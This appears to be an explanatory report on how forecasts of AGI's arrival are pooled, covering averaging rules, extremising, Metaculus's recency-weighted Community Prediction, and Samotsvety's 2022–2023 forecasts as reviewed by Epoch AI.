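The geometric pool multiplies the forecasts for each row, takes the square root and rescales the results to add up to 100%. It gives AGI by 2040 a 44% chance, although both forecasters said 50%. If the publisher had merged the first two rows before pooling, the answer would have been 50%. The arithmetic mean gives 50% in both cases. The result of pooling date forecasts geometrically can therefore depend on whether one pools the chance of arrival *by* each year or *in* each year.

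Each mean also suits a particular scoring rule. The Brier score is the squared difference between a probability and the outcome (1 or 0), averaged over questions, and lower is better. Suppose a reader has forecasts of 10% and 50% and can either pick one at random or pool them. Under the Brier score, the arithmetic mean of 30% beats the random pick by 0.04 on average, whether or not the event happens, and this is the largest guaranteed gain. Under the logarithmic rule, the geometric mean of the odds, equivalent to 25%, gives the largest guaranteed gain, about 0.11.

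*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the arithmetic mean, using the example of a reader who has heard 10% from one expert and 1% from another and doesn't know which to trust. The arithmetic mean is 5.5%, and the geometric mean of odds is 3.2%. The essay's advice is correct if exactly one of the experts is right. The case for it is weaker if each expert has already taken the other's arguments into account, because the two forecasts then no longer represent separate views of the world.

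### Tests on questions with known answers

Ville Satopää and colleagues (2014) compared pooling rules on forecasts from about 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions. The geometric mean of odds had a better Brier score than the arithmetic mean or the median, and extremising improved it further. The best values of d ranged from about 1.2 to 3.9. David Seaver (1978) found little difference between the two means in an experiment with 11 groups of four people and 100 general-knowledge questions, but the forecasts all lay between 5% and 95%, where the two means tend to be close.

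Jonathan Baron and colleagues (2014) offer two explanations for why extremising works. One is that forecasters who know they may be missing evidence stay close to 50%, so their average is also cautious, even when the group has most of the evidence between them. The other is that random errors drag the average towards the middle because the probability scale has ends. Someone whose best estimate is 99% can easily slip to 80% by mistake but can't go above 100%.

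As a larger test, the table shows how several rules would have scored on 899 yes-or-no Metaculus questions that had resolved by about the end of 2021. In the second and third columns of scores, recent forecasts get more weight, as they do on Metaculus. Log loss is the logarithmic score with its sign reversed, so lower is better throughout.

| Rule | Brier score, equal weights | Brier score, recent forecasts weighted | Log loss, recent forecasts weighted |
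|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.138 | 0.122 | 0.392 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.121 | 0.381 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.130 | 0.116 | 0.370 |
| The same, extremised (d about 1.5) | 0.126 | 0.111 | 0.350 |
| The same, extremised away from 36% instead of 50% | 0.120 | 0.106 | 0.340 |

For comparison, a forecaster who gave every question a 36% probability, the share of these questions that resolved "yes", would have had a Brier score of 0.230. The geometric mean of odds beat the arithmetic mean under both scoring rules, but giving recent forecasts more weight helped more than switching from one mean to the other. Weighting by past performance also did well. The Metaculus Prediction, which used such weights until Metaculus retired it in November 2024, had a Brier score of 0.111 on the 774 questions where it was available, though it had already begun to do worse on the more recent questions.

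The gains from extremising are less secure, since d = 1.5 and the 36% both come from the same questions used for the test. A larger power can make forecasts worse, as it did on an earlier set of 847 questions, where d = 2.5 raised the log loss from 0.370 to 0.386. The Metaculus crowd was also 22% underconfident before 2020 but only 4% afterwards, by Metaculus's own measure, so a correction fitted to old questions may be too strong for new ones. Choosing d each time from the previous hundred questions gave almost the same results over the latest 200 or so as the plain geometric mean of odds and the median.

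Neyman and Roughgarden look for a way to choose the amount of extremising without fitting it to past results. They imagine an adversary who distributes evidence among the experts to make a pooling rule perform as badly as possible. The adversary must obey one condition, roughly that each extra expert adds less information than the one before, which rules out cases like the two coins. They then ask what share of the possible improvement over the base rate a rule can guarantee. The maximum is the improvement that someone with all the experts' evidence would achieve.

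With two experts, trusting one at random guarantees 50% of the improvement, averaging guarantees 71%, and averaging and then extremising away from the base rate guarantees 76%. With seven experts, the figures are 14%, 25% and 31%. The recommended extremising factor approaches √3, or about 1.73, as the group grows. On the 899 Metaculus questions, the factor from the theory did about as well as the one fitted to the data, with a Brier score of 0.111 when forecasts were extremised away from 50%.

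This is encouraging, but the theorem covers estimates of quantities such as economic growth, and its proof doesn't justify applying it to log-odds. The factor is also a compromise between not extremising at all, which is best when the experts all have the same evidence, and extremising a lot, which is best when their evidence is independent.

More recent comparisons focus less on the geometric mean of odds. Hassoun, MacKay and Powell (2025), in *Kairosis*, used 650 Metaculus questions with an average of 893 forecasts each. With equal weights, the median had a Brier score of 0.143 and the arithmetic mean 0.147. That gap is smaller than the uncertainty in either score, but the mean did clearly worse when they compared the two question by question. Their own method detects when the forecasts shifted, perhaps because of news, and gives less weight to earlier ones. This improved the median's score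 to 0.137. A simpler rule that steadily reduced the weight of forecasts as they aged worsened the score to 0.151. It may have reduced the weights so quickly that only a few dozen forecasts still counted.

The median also generally beat the arithmetic mean in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026), which pooled the first thirty forecasts on each question in a forecasting tournament.

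*Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) pooled forecasts from language models instead of people. Across 1,121 pairs of models, the arithmetic mean did at least as well as both members in 66% of pairs, compared with 61% for the geometric mean of odds. Learning the weights from other questions with known answers raised these figures to 96% and 91%. The learned weights didn't have to add up to 1, so they could also correct for models whose probabilities tended to be too high. Nobody can learn weights for AGI dates this way, because no question about AGI's arrival has resolved "yes".

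Overall, the geometric mean of odds did better than the arithmetic mean in tests on crowds of people, with the median usually in between. But the differences are small, and who gets the most weight seems to matter more.

### Pooling whole curves

A forecast of when AGI will arrive is a curve of probabilities across dates, so a publisher also has to decide what to average. Suppose Ruth's median date is 2030 and Karl's is 2070. The publisher could pick a date and average the probabilities that Ruth and Karl give for it.

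| By the end of | Ruth | Karl | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 50% | 2% | 26% | 12.5% |
| 2040 | 90% | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| 2070 | 98% | 50% | 74% | 87.5% |

The other option is to take a probability and average the dates at which their curves reach it.

| Probability of arrival | Ruth's date | Karl's date | Average date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2028 | 2040 | 2034 |
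| 50% | 2030 | 2070 | 2050 |
| 90% | 2040 | 2120 | 2080 |

Averaging probabilities gives a median arrival date of 2040, and averaging dates gives 2050. The difference matters even more in the near term, where averaging probabilities gives a 26% chance of AGI by 2030, while averaging dates doesn't give a 10% chance until 2034.

Averaging probabilities assumes that Ruth and Karl hold rival views and either could be right, so the pooled curve keeps Ruth's high chance of an early arrival and Karl's high chance of a late one. Averaging dates treats their disagreement as measurement error around some date in the middle. That would make sense if they had similar views and one tended to guess later, but it makes little sense if they disagree about how AI works, since Ruth expects AGI to have been around for twenty years by the pooled median of 2050.

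The median of everyone's median dates belongs with the second method, and for Ruth and Karl it is also 2050. A publisher who reports "the median forecast" may mean this date or the date when a pooled curve reaches 50%. Surveys fit a curve, often a gamma curve, to each person's answers so that they can average probabilities at any date.

In the first table, the arithmetic and geometric curves both reach 50% in 2040. Tammet and colleagues prove that, for any two forecasts, both rules give a probability on the same side of 50%. With two forecasters, the choice of mean therefore can't change the pooled median date, but in the table it changes the chance of AGI by 2030 from one in four to one in eight. With three or more forecasters, the choice can change the median as well.

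Extremising away from 50% makes the curve steeper but never moves the median date, because a pooled 50% stays at 50%. With d = 1.5, the geometric figure for 2030 falls from 12.5% to 5%, and the figure for 2070 rises from 87.5% to 95%. A government worried about an early arrival should therefore ask whether the publisher extremised, even if the headline year is the same either way.

Publishers must also choose which single number to report from the pooled curve. *Metaculus and medians* criticises Metaculus for reporting the median. On a question about monkeypox infections in 2022, the median was about 248,000, but the mean was about 1.7 million because forecasters allowed for a small chance of a huge outbreak. In the discussion that followed, the author agreed that the median makes more sense for an AGI date.

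### Forecasters who think AGI may never come

Averaging median dates doesn't work if a forecaster thinks AGI will probably never arrive. Suppose Lena gives it a 2% chance of arriving by 2030, 10% by 2040, 20% by 2060 and 40% ever. Her probability never reaches 50%, so she has no median date to average with Ruth's 2030.

Leaving Lena out would ignore her opinion and make the pooled median 2030. The publisher could instead ask for her median date on the assumption that AGI does arrive. Her curve reaches 20%, half of its final 40%, in 2060, and averaging that date with Ruth's 2030 gives 2045. The Forecasting Research Institute did this with its panel, and it is reasonable if the publisher prints the chance of "never" beside the date.

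Averaging probabilities needs no special treatment for "never", which counts as "not yet" at every date. Lena gives "never" a 60% chance. Averaging her curve with Ruth's gives a median of 2040, and the pooled curve levels off at about 70%, leaving about 30% for "never". Taking the median of the forecasters' dates also works if "never" is treated as later than any year. For Ruth, Karl and Lena, that median is 2070.

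The geometric mean of odds lets one forecaster who is certain that AGI will never come overrule everyone else. If nine people give a 50% chance by 2040 and the tenth gives 0%, the geometric mean of odds is zero, while the arithmetic mean is 45% and the median is 50%. Replacing the 0% with 0.1% gives 33%, and replacing it with 0.01% gives 28%, so the result depends on an arbitrary minimum that the publisher has to choose. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that Samotsvety trims extreme forecasts before taking the geometric mean of odds, which avoids the problem but discards the sceptic's opinion.

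## How Metaculus turns forecasts into one curve

Metaculus publishes one curve, the Community Prediction, for each AGI question. It is a weighted average of the forecasters' curves, and the newest forecasts get by far the most weight. On a question with 1,900 forecasters, the most recent 59 get half of the total weight.

### Entering a forecast

Ines, a forecaster, thinks there is a 60% chance that current methods will lead to AGI, in which case she expects it around 2031. If they don't, someone will have to invent new methods, and she expects AGI around 2060.

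Ines can enter both possibilities with the Metaculus sliders. She uses each set of sliders to choose the centre and quartiles of one hump of probability, called a logistic distribution. She can combine up to five humps and give each a weight. Metaculus announced in March 2025 that forecasters could also use the keyboard.

For a symmetrical logistic hump with centre m and width s, the probability that AGI has arrived by date t is 1 / (1 + e^(−(t − m)/s)). The quartiles lie about 1.1 × s on either side of m. Ines puts the quartiles of her early hump at 2029 and 2033, and those of her late hump at 2045 and 2075.

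| Arrival by | Early hump (weight 60%) | Late hump (weight 40%) | Ines's curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 37% | 10% | 26% |
| 2033 | 75% | 12% | 50% |
| 2040 | 99% | 19% | 67% |
| 2053 | 100% | 37% | 75% |
| 2075 | 100% | 75% | 90% |

With a single hump, she would have had to pick one of her two stories or blend them. A single hump can also imply more confidence than a forecaster intends. Someone who thinks "around 2035, give or take five years" might set the quartiles at 2030 and 2040. A symmetrical hump then gives a 90% chance of AGI by 2045 and a 99.6% chance by 2060, probabilities the forecaster may never have considered.

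The essay *Metaculus and medians* gives an example from the 2022 monkeypox question, where a user who set the quartiles at 743,000 and 15 million infections was implying an average of nearly 30 million. The essay suggests that forecasters probably think carefully about the middle of their curves and very little about the ends. If the same is true of AGI forecasts, the published chance that AGI arrives in the next two years depends partly on the shape of the curves that the sliders produce.

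A question with an open upper bound can resolve beyond the end of its scale. Metaculus resolved a question about the first flight of a SpaceX Super Heavy booster as "later than March 29, 2022", because the scale ended on that date and the booster hadn't flown yet. On a question whose scale ends in 2200, AGI in 2250 and no AGI ever would count as the same answer.

When Metaculus scores the curve, it adds an even layer of probability across the scale, with a height of 0.01, or about 1% of the total. Without this layer, the logarithmic rule would give an infinitely bad score to a forecaster who assigned no probability to the true date.

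### From many curves to one

Metaculus combines the forecasts in four steps:

- It keeps only the latest forecast from each person.
- It numbers these forecasts from oldest to newest, starting at 1.
- It gives forecast number n a weight proportional to e^√n, where e is about 2.718.
- For each date, it takes the weighted average of the probabilities that AGI has arrived by then.

Suppose only Karl, Nora and Ruth have forecast, in that order.

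| Forecaster | n | e^√n | Share of the weight | Chance of AGI by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karl | 1 | 2.72 | 22% | 2% |
| Nora | 2 | 4.11 | 33% | 25% |
| Ruth | 3 | 5.65 | 45% | 50% |

The weighted average for 2030 is 31%, compared with 26% if all three counted equally.

Now Karl comes back and decides that he still agrees with his forecast. Metaculus lets him reaffirm it, which means submitting the same curve again. He becomes number 3, Nora drops to 1 and Ruth to 2, and the published chance of AGI by 2030 falls from 31% to 23%, although nobody has changed their mind. With 1,900 forecasters, one person reaffirming works in the same way but has a much smaller effect.

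Metaculus's FAQ introduces the Community Prediction as "based on the median of user forecasts weighted by recency", which is correct for yes-or-no questions but can mislead readers about numeric ones. For numeric questions, Metaculus describes the default method as an "average (aka mixture of distributions)" in its analysis of a spring 2026 tournament for forecasting bots, and notes that the Community Prediction also weights forecasts by recency. The AGI curves are almost certainly weighted averages too, because the FAQ treats numeric and date questions as two versions of the same type.

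After averaging the forecasters' curves, Metaculus uses the date at which the averaged curve reaches 50% as its headline figure. This date is the median of the averaged curve, not the median of the forecasters' own median dates.

The distinction also affects comparisons between questions. If Karl, Nora and Ruth answered a yes-or-no question about whether AGI will arrive by 2030, the weighted median would be Nora's 25%. If they were asked for a date instead, the same beliefs would produce a 31% chance of AGI by 2030. Forecasts on two Metaculus questions about AGI can therefore differ by a few points even when the forecasters are consistent.

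Programmers can check the method in the website's code, which Metaculus keeps on GitHub. Sylvain (2024) announced that Metaculus was making its software open source in *A Massive Rewrite, A Slate of Improvements, and Going Open Source*. In downloaded forecasts, the Community Prediction appears as "recency_weighted", a name Metaculus introduced when it changed its data interface.

### How many people shape the current date

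The general AI question had about 1,800 forecasters in October 2025. The table shows how the formula would divide the weight among 1,900 standing forecasts. Metaculus does not publish these shares, which are calculated from e^√n.

| Most recent forecasters | Combined share of the weight |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2% |
| 44 | 41% |
| 59 | 50% |
| 100 | 70% |
| 200 | 91% |
| 500 | 99.8% |

The earliest 1,000 forecasters together have about 0.0005% of the weight, so the chart would look the same even if they had all entered 2150 as their median date.

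The headline count of forecasters therefore greatly overstates how many people shape the current date. One way to put a number on this is to ask how many equally weighted forecasters would cancel out random error as well as these 1,900 do. Dividing the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights gives about 168. If each forecaster misses the true date by ten years and their errors are unrelated, an average of 168 dates typically misses by about nine months, and an average of 1,900 by about three. (Metaculus averages curves instead of dates, so this is only a rough guide.)

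So the crowd is still large enough to remove most random error. The weights matter more for bias, because recent forecasters may not be typical of all forecasters. Suppose 1,900 people all give AGI a 50% chance by 2033. A company then releases an impressive model, and 44 of the forecasters raise their forecasts to 70%. The Community Prediction rises to 58%, compared with 50.5% if all forecasts had equal weight.

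Which figure is better depends on why the other 1,856 didn't log in. If they saw the news and thought it unimportant, 50.5% is closer to what the group believes. If most of them haven't looked at the question since 2022, the 44 are probably a better guide to what the rest would say today. The formula suits the second case, which must be common on a question that has been open for more than six years. But someone who sees no reason to change a forecast also has little reason to visit the page, so the curve is likely to move too far when only some forecasters think the news matters.

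The number 44 is roughly the square root of 1,900. On any large question, the most recent √N of N forecasters hold about 40% of the weight. That means the latest 10 people on a question with 100 forecasters, or the latest 100 on a question with 10,000. The curve is therefore harder to move on a popular question than on an obscure one, but the difference is much smaller than under equal weights, where the number of people needed to hold 40% would grow in proportion to N.

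The weights depend on the order of the forecasts, not their age. The question about learning Montezuma's Revenge in under 30 minutes had 62 forecasters in November 2025, so the newest had about 7% of the weight. That forecaster would keep the 7% for years if nobody else made or updated a forecast. On a busy question where ten people forecast or update each week, half of the weight shifts to newer forecasts in about six weeks.

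### Old forecasts and automatic withdrawal

A forecast about a date becomes outdated even if nothing happens. Nora gives AGI a 15% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, and her median is 2035. If 2028 ends without AGI, she should spread that 15% across the remaining dates, which moves her median to about 2040. If she doesn't return to the site, her old curve stays there with a median of 2035.

Metaculus gives older forecasts less weight and can also remove them. By default, it withdraws a forecast once it has stood for 10% of the question's lifetime, unless the forecaster updates or reaffirms it. Forecasters can also withdraw their own forecasts manually.

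On a question that is open for three months, 10% is about nine days. On the AGI questions, it is much longer.

| Question | Open | Forecasts lapse after |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | 2020 to 2200 | 18 years |
| General AI | 2020 to the end of 2199 | 18 years |
| Long, informed, adversarial Turing test | 2022 to 2100 | nearly 8 years |
| A question that closes in 2080, for comparison | 2020 to 2080 | 6 years |

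A forecast made when the weakly general AI question opened would stand until January 2038. By then, newer systems would have replaced several generations of AI since the forecaster last looked at the question.

Metaculus announced "Important Updates to Prediction Auto-withdrawal" on June 18, 2025, so some form of the feature probably existed before then. Whether the rule covers earlier forecasts doesn't yet matter for the AGI questions, because their oldest forecasts were less than seven years old in October 2026, well short of the limit. At the default setting, automatic withdrawal therefore can't have removed any forecasts from either question, and only the recency weights have reduced the influence of old ones.

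Removing old forecasts would change the curve more than their tiny weights suggest. Suppose Metaculus removed the oldest 1,000 of the 1,900 forecasts. The rest would be renumbered, making the newest forecast number 900 instead of 1,900. Because √n rises faster at lower numbers, the weights would then drop more sharply from newer forecasts to older ones. The latest 44 forecasters would go from 41% of the weight to 54%, and the latest 40 would hold half of it. The old forecasts have almost no direct effect on the date, but their presence spreads the weight more evenly among the recent ones.

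### What forecasters see, and why bots don't count

When a question opens, Metaculus hides the Community Prediction for a while because seeing the first few forecasts might sway people who forecast later.

The two main AGI questions opened in 2020, long enough ago that forecasters can now see the published curve before they enter their own. Those who don't trust their own judgment can copy it. A copied forecast raises the number of forecasters without adding evidence. It also makes the curve slower to change, because the copier counts among the most recent forecasters while repeating what the group thought a moment earlier.

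People who have all looked at the same aggregate have less independent evidence, which is also a reason to be glad that the Community Prediction isn't extremised.

Metaculus excludes bots from the Community Prediction by default. This matters more than it would on a site that weighted all forecasters equally, because Metaculus gives much more weight to recent forecasts and a program can easily submit a new one every night. If 59 bots did so on a question with 1,841 human forecasters, they would hold half of the total weight each morning, and the humans could regain it only by forecasting more often than the bots.

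Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament had 173 bots, 62 of them run by Metaculus itself. On 99 shared questions, a team of leading bots scored 1.25 points below a team of ten professional forecasters, with an uncertainty range of −4.87 to 2.37, where zero means equal performance. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots had been 20 points behind. The 99 questions were about events within a few months, so the result doesn't show that bots can predict well when AGI will arrive. But if a crowd of bots entered similar forecasts every night, they would far outweigh the human opinion that readers think they are getting.

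### The retired Metaculus Prediction

The Metaculus Prediction used the same forecasts as the Community Prediction but gave more weight to people with better records. The formula then moved the resulting probability closer to 0% or 100%, according to *wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best of the best*, an analysis of Metaculus data on yes-or-no questions.

Suppose Ruth has scored well on hundreds of questions and Karl has scored badly. Karl's forecast gets more weight than Ruth's in the Community Prediction as soon as he reaffirms it, but the Metaculus Prediction would still have reduced its weight because of his poor record.

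The exact formula for the Metaculus Prediction was proprietary, so outsiders couldn't work out who was shaping a given forecast. Once a question's Community Prediction was visible, the site also hid the Metaculus Prediction until the question closed, which for the AGI questions would have been in about 2200. The Metaculus dates that newspapers print are Community Predictions.

The Metaculus Prediction was barely more accurate than the simpler Community Prediction. Metaculus's FAQ gives their Brier scores as 0.107 and 0.108, respectively. Such a small gain makes it hard to justify a formula that nobody outside the company can check, whatever Metaculus's own reasons were for dropping it.

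### Should everyone count equally?

Critics of Metaculus complain that it ignores expertise. *Metaculus and medians* quotes one who says that a random person making things up is "weighted as much as an expert". His example was a question about whether Tether, a cryptocurrency, would collapse in 2021. He was sure the true chance was far below the published one, but Metaculus let him back his judgment with only one forecast. On a prediction market, he could have kept selling until the price came down.

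Metaculus gives more weight to newer forecasts. If 500 of a question's 1,900 forecasters forecast or update after an expert does, the newest of them has about 480 times her weight, even if that person is new to Metaculus and has never read a paper about AI. A critic who wants experts to count for more should find this rule worse than equal weighting.

Forecasters can enter a narrow curve to show confidence about the date, but they have no way to show confidence that they know better than the other forecasters. Suppose the published curve looks like Nora's, with a median of 2035, and an expert who is certain that AGI will never be built adds her forecast. Even as the newest of 1,901 forecasters, she delays the published median by only about four months.

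If 44 like-minded sceptics all forecast on the same afternoon, they would hold 40% of the weight, and the published median would move from 2035 to the late 2070s. It would drift back as other people forecast. The formula therefore limits the influence of any single forecaster, however wrong or insightful, but it offers much less protection against a small organised group.

Metaculus defends its approach by citing its honest scoring, its track record and the usual arguments for crowds. Experts can also explain what they know in the comments, and Metaculus encourages forecasters to do this so that they learn from one another. An explanation that persuades 44 people to update their forecasts will move the curve far more than any extra weight Metaculus would plausibly give to one person.

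The best evidence for the reply comes from *wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best of the best*, which rebuilt the Community Prediction using only the top 5, 10 and so on up to 30 forecasters, chosen by past performance. These small groups almost always did worse on average than the full crowd. Simply dropping everyone without an outstanding record would therefore probably make Metaculus less accurate.

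But a larger crowd can be less accurate if enough of its members are poor forecasters. In the spring 2026 bot tournament, teams of the best 2 to 10 bots performed about equally well. Adding weaker bots made the team worse, until the decline levelled off at around 50 members. The result may not carry over to humans, since many bots run on the same few language models and so may share more of their mistakes than people do.

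Neither test covers the critic's main case, where one person knows something the crowd doesn't. A group can be right on average across hundreds of questions and still ignore the one member who is right about Tether. On Metaculus, that member has to persuade the others in the comments or wait for the question to resolve. The wait was at most a year for the Tether question, but it could be decades for AGI.

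## How Samotsvety made its AGI forecast

In January 2023, eight members of Samotsvety estimated about a 30% chance of AGI by 2030 and 63% by 2050. Websites still cite the result, sometimes with the wrong year. Samotsvety published every member's answers, so anyone can redo the arithmetic.

### The team and its record

Misha Yagudin, Nuño Sempere and Eli Lifland started Samotsvety as a team on the tournament site Foretell. In the 2020 season they finished fifth, sixth and seventh as individuals and first as a team, with a relative score (lower is better) of -0.912 against -0.062 for the runner-up, according to Samotsvety. In 2021, members took first, second, fourth and fifth place. The team scored -3.259 that year, compared with -0.267 for a group the site called "Pro Forecasters".

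A relative score compares a forecaster's Brier scores with other people's on the same questions, and negative is better. Average Brier scores can't differ by more than 2, even on the 0-to-2 scale, so -3.259 must be a total over many questions. A team that answers more questions can build up a bigger total. The blogger Scott Alexander, whom Samotsvety quotes on its home page, called the team "around twice as good as the next-best team". Dividing Samotsvety's score by the runner-up's would make it nearly four times as good in 2021 and fifteen times as good in 2020, so such ratios probably mean little. The team clearly won, but we can't tell from the totals how large its advantage was on a typical question.

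Scores on Good Judgment Open, where the team found many of its later members, are easier to interpret. Twelve of the sixteen people on Samotsvety's list give their Brier score there next to the median forecaster's, and theirs are between 18% and 37% lower. Good Judgment Open uses the 0-to-2 scale, so these scores aren't comparable with those of Metaculus. The team recruited people because they had done well, though, and anyone near the top of a ranking has probably had some luck, so their earlier scores may slightly overstate their skill.

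The team itself raises a more serious caveat, that its record comes mostly from questions about geopolitics and technology that resolve within 12 months. Also, three or four people won the tournaments, while eight contributed to the AGI forecast.

Samotsvety says that about five of the eleven members who forecast in 2022 had some expertise in AI. Lifland, for example, had done some undergraduate research on making AI systems robust to inputs designed to fool them. Most members had read a long report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on whether power-seeking AI could cause an existential catastrophe, and they discussed it section by section over a few weekly meetings. Those short of time skimmed it or watched a presentation.

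### The September 2022 round

Samotsvety's first published AGI forecast began when Lifland mentioned the team's views on AI in a book review and a commenter asked for the numbers. The FTX Foundation separately sent three questions about AGI. Lifland surveyed the team, and eleven people answered, including him. For each question, he dropped the highest and lowest forecasts and pooled the rest.

| Question | All eleven members | Range | Five members not close to effective altruism before joining |
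|---|---|---|---|
| TAI by 2100, if no catastrophe comes first | 81% | 45–99.5% | 86% |
| "AGI" within 20 years, as the FTX Foundation defined it | 32% | 10–70% | 26% |
| The same by 2100 | 73% | 45–80% | 77% |

Lifland added the last column to reduce concerns about in-group bias. The five outsiders were slightly more confident than the whole team that AI would transform the world by 2100, but somewhat less confident that it would do so within 20 years. If he trimmed the outsiders' answers in the same way, each of their figures rests on only three forecasts. Several of the five had also become more involved in effective altruism since joining the team.

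The outsiders differed more on danger, giving a 14% chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100, compared with 25% for the whole team. So forecasters with a background in effective altruism seem to worry more about AI, but they don't consistently expect AGI sooner or later than the others.

The possibility of catastrophe also affects the forecasts. One member gave TAI a 99.5% chance by 2100 if no catastrophe came first, but nobody gave the foundation's "AGI" more than 80% when the question left out that condition. If that member treated the two terms as equivalent, they must have thought there was at least about a 20% chance that a catastrophe would prevent AGI this century. The members didn't have time to write up their reasons, so Lifland couldn't publish them.

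### The January 2023 forecast

A few months later, Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, asked the team to update its forecast for a review it was preparing on AI timelines. Members met on January 21, 2023, and published the results three days later.

Samotsvety adapted its definition of AGI from a Metaculus question about an adversarial Turing test. Under this definition, AGI arrives when someone develops a system that could pass such a test against a human opponent who has access to experts on various topics. The opponent must be in the top 5% of the population at answering general and specific knowledge questions. The human players try in good faith to show that they are human. The machine passes if at least half the judges rate it as more human than at least a third of the human players.

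With three human players, that means half the judges must rank the machine above at least one human. A machine that was indistinguishable from a person would avoid last place with three judges in four by chance. So a machine can be slightly easier to spot than a person and still pass, though the opponents and judges make the test hard.

Samotsvety told forecasters to interpret the definition of AGI "in spirit" rather than literally, to avoid awkward edge cases. Each forecaster estimated how likely AGI was to arrive by each of three dates, and also gave the dates by which they thought that likelihood would reach three given levels.

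| Forecaster | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | 10% year | 50% year | 90% year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 39% | 75% | 78% | 2028 | 2034 | none |
| F3 | 28% | 70% | 87% | 2027 | 2039 | 2120 |
| F4 | 26% | 58% | 93% | 2025 | 2039 | 2088 |
| F5 | 35% | 73% | 91% | 2025 | 2037 | 2075 |
| F6 | 40% | 65% | 80% | 2025 | 2035 | none |
| F7 | 33% | 65% | 80% | 2026 | 2037 | 2250 |
| F8 | 20% | 50% | 70% | 2026 | 2050 | 2200 |
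| F9 | 23% | 44% | 67% | 2026 | 2060 | 2250 |

There is no F2, and the post doesn't explain why. It lists ten people who made forecasts or joined the discussion but doesn't match their names to the rows.

F1 doesn't reach 10% until 2028, later than anyone else, but gives 39% by 2030, the second-highest figure in the column. That is an oddly sharp rise of 29 percentage points in about two years, followed by only 11 points over the next four. F1 may have expected something specific around 2029, or may have answered the two kinds of question without checking one against the other. F1 adds only 3 points between 2050 and 2100.

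The 2030 figures also depend heavily on whether China blockades or invades Taiwan, where most of the world's advanced AI chips are made. According to a footnote, the chance of AGI by 2030 would be roughly 20% higher if China did neither. If that is a relative increase, the forecast would rise from about 30% to 37%. For both figures to hold, the team must have put the chance of a conflict at about one in six if a conflict would rule out AGI by 2030, and higher if AGI could still arrive.

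### Combining the eight answers

For 2030, the pooling rule makes almost no difference, because the members broadly agree. It matters more for the later dates.

| | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 30.5% | 30.5% | 30.0% |
| By 2050 | 62.5% | 65% | 63.0% |
| By 2100 | 80.8% | 80% | 82.5% |
| 10% year | 2026 | 2026 | – |
| 50% year | 2041 | 2038 | – |
| 90% year, from six members | 2164 | 2160 | – |
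| 90% year, from all eight | – | 2225 | – |

The date usually quoted, 2041, is the mean of the members' 50% years. F8's 2050 and F9's 2060 raise the mean, which would be 2037 without them. The median, 2038, is closer to what a typical member thought.

Samotsvety gave 2164 as the year by which the chance of AGI having arrived reaches 90%. This is a mean that leaves out two members, who gave no year because they put the chance of AGI *ever* arriving at between 80% and 90%. F1 cited the risk of a catastrophe from which humanity couldn't recover, and F6 cited existential risks other than misaligned AI. The mean therefore excludes the two members who most doubted that the chance would ever reach 90%. Counting their answers as "never" moves the median to 2225 and makes it impossible to calculate a mean.

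The post also gives ranges that are easy to misread. The 31% for 2030, for example, has a "95% CI" of 16% to 45%. CI normally stands for confidence interval, but according to a footnote, this range is the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations of the members' answers, so it measures how much they disagreed with one another. A conventional 95% confidence interval for their average would run from about 24% to 37%, and would cover only the random error from asking eight people instead of many.

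The post gives a 50% range of 2035 to 2047 for the 50% year. The members' own curves give AGI only about a 20% chance of arriving between those years, though a reader could easily take the range to mean an even chance. Their quartile range runs from about 2029 to the later part of the century. For the 90% year, the "95% CI" starts in 2008, fifteen years before the forecast, because the formula assumes that the answers spread evenly on both sides of the mean.

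### Why the forecast rose

The post describes the team's earlier figures of 32% by late 2042 and 73% by 2100 as "a bit lower" than the new ones. That is fair for 2100 but understates the change for 2042. Joining each member's points with straight lines and averaging the results gives about 52% by the end of 2042, 20 points above the figure the team gave less than five months earlier.

Samotsvety gives three reasons. First, members had spent more time on the arguments, including how much to worry that they were hearing a biased selection of them. Second, they had used the latest AI systems and watched other people build on them, and Microsoft was in talks to invest billions more in OpenAI. (OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, between the two rounds.) Third, they relied less on base rates than before and more on "direct considerations", such as what AI progress might look like year by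 year and the chances of a slowdown or a war over Taiwan.

The third reason probably matters a lot, because base rates give much lower figures. Some members still used Laplace's law as one of their methods. It estimates the chance of something that has never happened, based on the number of failures so far. After n years without success, the chance of success within the next N years is N / (n + N + 1). If AI research began in 1956, there had been 67 years without AGI by the start of 2023. The chance of AGI would then be 8 / (67 + 8 + 1), or 11%, by the end of 2030 and 29% by the end of 2050.

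More careful versions of this method give even lower probabilities. Laplace's law implausibly implies that AGI had a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research. Tom Davidson's "semi-informative priors" start from more plausible chances and also account for inputs such as the number of researchers and computing power. According to Epoch AI's summary, they give AGI a 6% chance of arriving by 2030 and an 11% chance by 2050. Samotsvety's 30% and 63% must therefore come mostly from judgments about AI itself.

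Some of the increase may come from a change in the question, a possibility the post doesn't discuss. The 20-year question was about a transformation of the economy or something as profound in 2022, but about a conversation test in 2023. Someone who expects AI to pass the test some years before it transforms the economy could give 32% to the 2022 question and 52% to the 2023 one without changing their mind.

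The group had also changed. The 2023 acknowledgements list eight of the eleven people from the 2022 round and two new names. If the three who left were among the sceptics, their departure would have raised the average. Trimming the extremes, as Lifland had done the first time, leaves the 2030 figure at 30%.

### Epoch AI's review and its median of 2043

Epoch AI collected ten forecasts for its review, five from explicit models and five from human judgment. Eight staff members then divided 100% of their trust among the forecasts in each group. They based each model's share on how likely they thought it was to be essentially right, and each forecaster's share on how likely they thought that forecaster was to be well calibrated on the subject.

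| Judgment-based forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median date | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samotsvety, January 2023 | 28% | 60% | 89% | 2043 | 0.40 |
| Metaculus, October 2022 | 29% | 63% | 83% | 2039 | 0.23 |
| Ajeya Cotra | 15% | 60% | 97% | 2040 | 0.17 |
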